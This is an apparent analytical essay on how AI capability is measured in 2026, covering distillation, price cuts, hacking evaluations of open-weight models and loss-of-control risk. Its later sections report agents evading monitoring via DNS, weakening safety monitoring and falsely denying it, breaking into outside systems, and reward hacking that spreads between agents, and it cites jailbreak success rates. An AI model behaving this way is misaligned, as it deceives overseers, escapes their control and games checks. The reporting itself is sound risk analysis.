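Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. It is the most direct way to turn peak capability into capability per dollar. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Alibaba used large Qwen3 models to train small ones with about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Reinforcement learning gives a model one number for a whole attempt, such as a pass or a fail, while a teacher can give feedback on every token.

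A company that distils its own model has an advantage over anyone who copies it from outside, because the company can see the probability the model assigned to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies don't reveal these probabilities to customers, so an outsider can learn only from the finished text.

OpenAI may have trained GPT-6.2 Sol by distillation. The model matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost, which is consistent with distillation, although better algorithms or a lower profit margin could have had the same result. Whatever the cause, the drop in cost supports the argument of the economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because the frontier companies' models are also getting cheaper at every level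 of performance.

### How much does distillation explain?

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have distilled American models on a very large scale without permission. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through intermediaries that hid their identities, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", Osmonbekov reports.

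The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by a Washington think tank, collects them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these figures and that they cover different periods. They include only what Anthropic detected on its own service. Still, they don't correspond to the quality of the models. Moonshot made the strongest Chinese model of the autumn with about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba.

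Some details of the agencies' case are also odd. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it announced only five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Five weeks is enough time to refine a nearly finished model, but probably not to build one around Fable's answers. When US officials first made claims about Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence for them, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

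The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That data would have cost little at list prices. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported had used 10,000 tokens, the total would have been under $40,000 at the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8, though DeepSeek may have made far more requests to other companies. The agencies' point is stronger if it is about the value of the data, since Anthropic and OpenAI spent far more to build the models that produced it.

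The timing of changes in the gap doesn't show how much copying helped China. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so the lead grew while copying was reportedly under way, but it might have grown more without the copying. SCSP concludes that benchmark results alone can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

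Several people who work on or follow these models think distillation is a real but secondary cause of Chinese progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher, says that outputs from frontier models give a new model a "fantastic" start in learning to reason but are not the main driver of that progress. Brookings considers distillation only a partial explanation, because Chinese developers have published real innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

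The newsletter Interconnected (not Interconnects) expects that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent developers more than large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have plenty of their own data. Followers could also distil other models. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now strong enough to learn from and may be easier to distil than closed ones.

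Distillation is only one of the ways American work reaches Chinese models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also list smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff, purchased training environments and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and because American companies could do something about it.

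The evidence best fits the view that distillation saves followers time and money, mainly in the later stages of training. Even without distillation, a tenfold gap in compute, with Chinese compute growing quickly, would produce a lag of about the observed size. But g is so uncertain that distillation could account for several months of catching up, and nobody outside the companies has a good way to measure its contribution.

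### The price cuts of 2026

Cheaper rivals can reduce a leader's profits even when they can't match its best model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Liu attributes these decisions to Chinese competition. Z.ai was charging $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, compared with $10 for Sonnet 5.

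OpenAI credited its own efficiency gains instead. Both explanations may be right, since competition gives a company a reason to pass on savings from efficiency. OpenAI cut Luna's price a day before DeepSeek released V4 Flash, so it wasn't reacting to that launch, although it may have expected something similar.

The price cut was much deeper for Luna than for Terra. This fits the competitive explanation, because Luna was the model that the cheapest Chinese developers could nearly match, but it would also fit larger efficiency gains on the smaller model.

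The cut removed most of DeepSeek's price advantage. Luna cost one and a half times as much per task as V4 Flash after the cut, and would have cost seven or eight times as much at its old price. A lead in price-performance is hard to keep for a company that trails in capability, because a richer company can lower its prices. Among the most capable models, where Anthropic and OpenAI had no Chinese rival, the autumn's cuts were only 20%.

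### From revenue to chips

Developers can spend revenue on chips to train their next model, so a lead in paid use can become a lead in peak capability. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about ten times as much as six leading Chinese developers. That ratio is close to the compute gap Epoch AI found between Anthropic and two of those developers.

Present revenue doesn't explain American spending, however. The $650 billion that the four big American companies have announced for 2026 is about six times the annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Most of the money has to come from the four companies' other businesses, from borrowing and from investors who expect revenue later. If those expectations fell, spending could shrink even while use of AI kept growing.

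Revenue from new customers also does less to help a Chinese developer get the best chips. US export controls limit which chips it can buy, and when Washington relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry, Brookings reports.

When chips are short, popularity can even hold back a developer's peak capability. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 to serve customers and 60,000 for training. If demand for its cheap model doubles and it can't buy more chips, only 20,000 are left for training. By the formula, this threefold cut in training compute sets it back about seven months if efficiency improves sixfold a year. An American company in this position could spend the extra revenue on more chips, but a Chinese one might have to turn customers away or release the weights so that other companies can serve them.

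## Which measure matters for catastrophic misuse?

Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm on a very large scale, such as disabling a country's hospitals or spreading a dangerous virus. Peak capability comes first, because a low price doesn't help an attacker if no model can do the job. Once a model can, its price affects how many people can afford to try, and how often. If the model's weights are public, its developer can't stop these people from using it.

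Most of the evidence comes from hacking, because testers can build a simulated company network and count how often a model breaks in.

### How a capability ages

The number of successful attacks is roughly

people who want to attack × share the developer doesn't refuse × attempts each can afford × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out some kind of attack and each has $1,000 to spend. With invented numbers, the danger might develop like this:

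| Stage | Chance of success | Cost of an attempt | Share not refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model can do it | 0 | any | any | 0 |
| One closed model can | 30% | $1,000 | 1% | 3 |
| The closed model gets cheaper | 30% | $100 | 1% | 30 |
| An open-weight model catches up | 30% | $100 | 100% | 3,000 |
| The open-weight model gets cheaper | 30% | $10 | 100% | 30,000 |

Until some model has the ability, the other columns don't matter. After that, the biggest single jump comes when the weights become public. Real defenders would keep fixing flaws, which would lower each attack's chance of success, while falling prices would bring in more attackers (the access effect).

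For a catastrophe, one success may be enough. If n attempts each succeed with probability R, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − R)^n

When each attempt has a 0.1% chance, ten attempts give about a 1% chance of a success and 1,000 attempts give 63%. Cheap attempts therefore matter most when each one is unlikely to work. (The formula assumes that attempts are independent.)

### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

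In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open-weight and closed models at hacking. The first of the paper's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

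Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the hacking frontier even when it was released.

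Together, the two tests put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks and because a model can get stuck through poor long-term planning as well as weak hacking. Its testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

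At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whether or not the run succeeded. The Opus run cost about 70 times as much as DeepSeek's, but an attacker who needs the whole network gains nothing from a run that stops partway.

Costs on tasks that both models solved every time better show how price affects an older capability. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a second comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about a 45th as much. DeepSeek's discount applies only to tasks that closed models could do months earlier.

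### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

Later results on The Last Ones show how quickly a new ability spread. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to publish.

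| Model | Date | Weights | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full attacks in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | closed | 15.6 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | open | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | open | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models tested by July | 2026 | closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was far behind in average steps, but an attacker can repeat a failed run. Kimi K3 succeeded in one run out of ten, so if each run cost $46, the same as with GLM-5.2, a completed attack would cost about $460 on average. That is much less than the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time.

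Retrying doesn't close every gap between models. UK AISI and CAISI also tested the models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is an exploit (a working attack on a flaw) that lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 didn't achieve it on any.

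The ability was expensive at first. *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (2026), a blog post from April, estimated that one success with Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500, and that a human expert could do the job for $1,750 to $2,625. The estimate for the model looks too high. If each run cost five times the $85 that AISI later reported for Opus 4.6, the three or four runs needed for a success would cost $1,300 to $1,700. The estimate for the expert may be too low, since it allows 14 hours and AISI estimates 20. On either set of numbers, Mythos Preview mattered because of what it could do, and any saving over an expert was modest.

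### Firefox and Chrome

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Epoch AI tested it on two real browsers (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The researchers gave the model only information that was public at the time, including security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. It built working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of compute each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours.

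The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Spread over six versions, that is at least $17,000 each. The $1,000 figure is the cost of attacking one more version once the preparation is done, so it applies better to an organised group than to a beginner. Mozilla has since fixed an unpublished flaw that the most recent attacks relied on.

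Epoch AI spent a similar sum on Chrome with the same model but had no successes, compared with six against the other browser, so the obstacle for Chrome was ability. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might still succeed.

### A network that an older model couldn't break

On 1 December, AISI published results for its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. The designers of The Last Ones planted a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy has none. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help on all 12 runs it completed, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

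Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median cost and time of a successful break-in were $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, on sale from July at a lower price per token than GPT-6 Astra, never broke in during the test, however much was spent on it. GPT-6 Astra made a break-in possible in the test in September, at a median of $429. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra cut that cost by 61%, but this probably adds few attackers, because almost anyone willing to pay $168 for access to a company's network would also pay $429.

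It can be hard to tell whether a model is incapable of a task or only needs more resources to complete it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The test also made break-ins easier than in real life. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and no security staff were watching for intruders. The lack of monitoring matters because *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found almost no progress in avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time on those tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI nonetheless describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

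AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the top level of its safety framework, for hacking. OpenAI defines the level by what a model can do on its own, such as planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. Leaving cost out of the definition is reasonable for deciding when a danger begins, but it means the rating can't show how the danger grows as the same ability gets cheaper.

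### Who can refuse an attacker?

Unlike the versions in these tests, the closed models sold to the public refuse many requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests where people try to persuade it to ignore its limits on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky and refuses more of their requests, so an attacker can't count on unlimited tries.

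None of this works once a developer publishes the weights. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI points out that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

In practice, open-weight models have refused little. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop UK AISI and CAISI's tests either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. Epoch AI's experience supports the main finding, however. It used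 GLM-5.3 through several companies' services, including Z.ai's, and met no refusals, although its researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home, so the companies that rent out chips or host the models could in principle refuse customers. Epoch AI's test suggests that they rarely do so now.

For an attacker whom closed developers would refuse, the peak capability that matters is that of the best open-weight model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies control access to powerful models, and that releases like Kimi K3's remove this control. However, closed models aren't entirely out of reach, because attackers also use illegal resellers, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

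### The defenders' head start

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. During those months, software companies and security teams can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get open-weight models with similar abilities, which nobody can stop them from using.

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and Fasano and colleagues say the selected organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The head start ended four or five months later, when GLM-5.3 arrived. Fasano and colleagues claim that both models can build complete exploits on their own, but not that they are equally good. AISI tried something similar in a two-week exercise, using frontier models to look for mistakes in a test version of its own research platform. It found a previously unknown one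 that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

So far the lag has been fairly stable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's hacking index. AISI warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that closed models had made in the spring. By December, AISI had evidence that one had. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new networks, though neither finished the hardest one. If a lag of four to seven months also holds for GPT-6 Astra, a model that can break into Zero Energy will become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027.

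A few months are enough only if defenders can find a flaw, write a fix and get users to install it in that time. Epoch AI's Firefox test shows how the last step can go wrong. Attackers can work out a flaw from its published fix and exploit it until the update reaches users, so fixing more flaws creates more of these openings. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which is still slower than the 48 hours GLM-5.3 needed.

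Defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers, according to Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official cited in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's failed attempt usually wastes only tokens. But an automated defence that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the kind of harm an attacker wants, so a careful organisation will want a person to approve such decisions, which takes time.

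It is still unclear whether AI favours attack or defence overall. Ament and colleagues decline to say how open-weight models will affect the balance. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has said that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but also that Britain may face an unprecedented rise in incidents. Both could be true if well-run organisations become safer while those slow to update fall further behind.

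### Biology

Biology may favour the attacker more than software does. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to every user. Scientists developed the first COVID-19 vaccines in record time, but almost eleven months still passed between the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 and the first approvals in December, and most of the world waited much longer for a dose. If a closed model could help someone make a new pathogen and an open-weight model could do the same four to seven months later, vaccines developed at that speed would arrive too late, and defenders might not know which pathogen to prepare for.

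Unlike hackers, attackers in biology also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so the price of the model matters less. If the laboratory work costs $50,000, cutting the AI bill from $1,000 to $10 saves the attacker only about 2%. For biology, the important questions are what the best models can contribute and whether anyone can refuse to provide it.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the result is evidence about refusals but weak evidence of how much the model would help. AISI warns against applying its hacking estimate to other fields, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter than four to seven months. GLM-5.2 was within nine percentage points of the best model on CAISI's two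 general science tests, but scored 21% against 57% on its test of building exploits. This suggests the lag may be shorter in scientific knowledge, though answering exam questions is very different from working in a laboratory.

### Has recorded harm risen?

Sceptics can reply that all these results come from tests, and that real attacks haven't increased in step. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, according to the security firm VulnCheck. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) likewise reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discoveries.

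One plausible reason is that attackers don't need new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, guesses that criminals still earn enough from years-old flaws that they have no reason to look for others. If so, peak capability could rise a long way without much effect on ordinary crime. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits the question after a wave of critical flaws in October. He thinks the risks have started to materialise, but that the strain on emergency teams looks like "the system working".

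The steady 1.4% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the total doubled. Attackers exploited at least 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 a year earlier. The share also leaves out flaws that attackers will exploit later. And a count of exploited flaws measures common, mostly small incidents, so it would look much the same even if the chance of a catastrophe had risen tenfold from a very low level.

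More recent evidence weakens the reply further. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegal resellers. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. The increase came from low prices and easy access to abilities that models have had for some time, as the later rows of the table would predict. Tests like Zero Energy are designed to detect new abilities, so they can't warn of a rise in attacks that depends on old ones.

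## Which measure matters for loss of control?

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the people who oversee them, in ways those people can't correct. Unlike misuse, it doesn't need anyone who wants to do harm. The expected number of such failures is roughly

runs × chance that the model acts against its overseers in a run × chance that they can't correct it

Suppose a model makes 10 million runs and misbehaves once in every 100,000. That gives 100 incidents. If people can undo 99 of them, the one they can't undo is a loss of control. Deployment at scale sets the number of runs. Peak capability mostly affects the chance that people can undo an incident, because a more able model is harder to catch and stop. Capability per dollar sets how many runs a stock of chips can support, including runs that do AI research. None of the three measures the chance of misbehaviour, which depends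 largely on how the developer trained the model.

### Too weak to be dangerous

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers and users don't want. It first claimed that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities, then discussed their training, their test results and its own monitoring.

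Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was lightweight and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

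If risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, that is a strong argument for watching peak capability. Good training might keep the next model safe too, but a more capable model may not have the same limits, so each one needs a fresh assessment.

The limits of models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success.

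The ability to conceal misbehavior would do the most to undermine efforts to correct AI systems. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) reports that current systems still seem bad at this, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. A model that could alter those logs could remove much of the evidence investigators now rely on.

The peak capability that matters for loss of control may be that of a model used only inside a company. On 15 July, Anthropic's most capable model was one that only its own staff used, and it was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. In a report that covers such models, Anthropic rates catastrophic harm as less likely to come from outside customers' use than from internal use. This is plausible, since agents inside a developer can work on the code and computers that produce the next model.

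### How often do agents misbehave?

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. ABC News reported two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

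People stopped or discovered these agents, so the cases fall short of loss of control. They support using deployed capability as the measure, because more copies with more access create more chances of failure. But nineteen cases are hard to interpret without the number of runs behind them, and even a known number of runs can mislead.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems. It found four, or one in 120 million. But three of the four had turned up earlier in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations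 in nine of 43 runs, about one in five. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's hacking safeguards were off.

The rates come from different models in different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. The number of runs that could do damage is a better guide to risk than the total number of runs. An agent with access to a company's servers, or to somebody's email and bank card, adds more risk than a chatbot that only answers questions.

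Volume also makes correction harder. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of Anthropic's transcripts. Reading them at a minute each would take one person about 74 working years. Anthropic had Claude read them, so the check depended on a model from the same family as those under investigation.

How much deployment matters depends on what kind of misalignment is likely. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, thinks AI systems that behaved reasonably on the vast majority of requests would still pose a serious risk through their behaviour on the rest. On that view, the number of runs matters a great deal. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt attributed most of the risk to systems that consistently have large unintended goals. A single such system could be enough if it were capable, which makes peak capability the more important measure.

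### Cheating that spreads between agents

Multiplying runs by a failure rate assumes that every copy fails at the same average rate, whatever the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether one agent's failure makes other agents more likely to fail. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to fit the fault, which the instructions forbade.

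When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's code, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling teams that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. The cheating rate was 94% among agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% among those who saw only honest work.

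Suppose two agents do the same job so that a disagreement between them will reveal cheating. If each cheats independently 7% of the time, both cheat in about 0.5% of cases. If the second agent sees the first agent's cheating accepted and copies it 94% of the time, both cheat in 6.6% of cases, about 13 times as often.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

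Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in every network. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

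The results vary by model, and the effect doesn't always last. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single bad test. Cheating to pass a faulty test is also very different from escaping human control.

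Something similar has happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were supposed to prove theorems. One found it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true, and the automatic checker accepted the proof. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misbehaviour that seems to have spread among OpenAI agents through a message board, but cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

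The number of copies isn't enough to predict failures. A thousand agents working separately for a thousand customers are probably safer than a thousand sharing one record, even if both groups do the same amount of work.

### From cheap copies to faster research

Price-performance matters because it sets how many copies of a model a company can run. The price per task fell by about 85% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. If OpenAI's own costs fell as much, the same chips could do almost seven times as many tasks.

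A company can put these copies to work on AI research, which could start a feedback loop. Suppose its chips can run 10,000 research agents, and the agents find a method that cuts the computation each one needs to a third. The same chips can then run 30,000. If the next improvement of that size takes twice as much work, the agents find it in two thirds of the time the first one took, and progress speeds up. If it takes five times as much work, it takes longer than the first, and the feedback loop fades.

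Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't grow, tripling the agents raises research output only by the square root of three, about 1.7 times. An improvement that needs twice as much work as the last one then takes about 15% longer. So whether the loop takes off depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how far extra agents can make up for a lack of experiments. If it did take off, a safety assessment could be out of date within weeks.

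METR looked for signs of the loop at Anthropic between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

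Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the labour behind this doubling. Capability depends on training compute times algorithmic efficiency. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, or 30-fold together. To double the pace, they must grow 900-fold a year (30 × 30). If compute still grows fivefold, efficiency has to grow 180-fold, which is about 2.9 times its old pace (6^2.9 ≈ 180). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

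She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires the square of that increase in research labour, or four- to ninefold. She raises this to roughly tenfold because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but METR had already treated such surveys as weak evidence in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report.

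The estimate is very sensitive to its starting point. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times, which by the same steps implies about three times the labour instead of ten. The figures also come from tests with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* suggests another possible cause, as it found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

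However, Cotra's opponents have also had to revise their positions. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is clear only when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. With public models alone, it could look like a single jump at Mythos.

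### Time horizons and the 2027 forecast

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would reach 160 hours, about a month's work, in roughly nine months.

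Time horizons measure peak capability. They don't show what an attempt costs or how many copies a company can run, and if a model fails half the time, somebody has to notice the failures. They also work best where success is easy to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task. Models had been clearly below it a year earlier.

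The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

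Their main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast shares that estimate's weaknesses. The estimate covers a single company and mostly well-defined tasks, and outsiders can't examine most of the evidence behind it. METR's Matt Putz also expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. A deeper objection is that the forecast depends on the speed-up continuing to grow. Cotra's own reasoning implies that AI's contribution must keep rising just to hold progress at its new pace, since the human workforce grows no faster than before.

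The forecast could be wrong by several years and still matter for safety. A company that argues its AI is safe because the system's abilities are limited needs to know how soon those limits will disappear, and even a modest chance that this happens in 2027 leaves little time to find a better argument.

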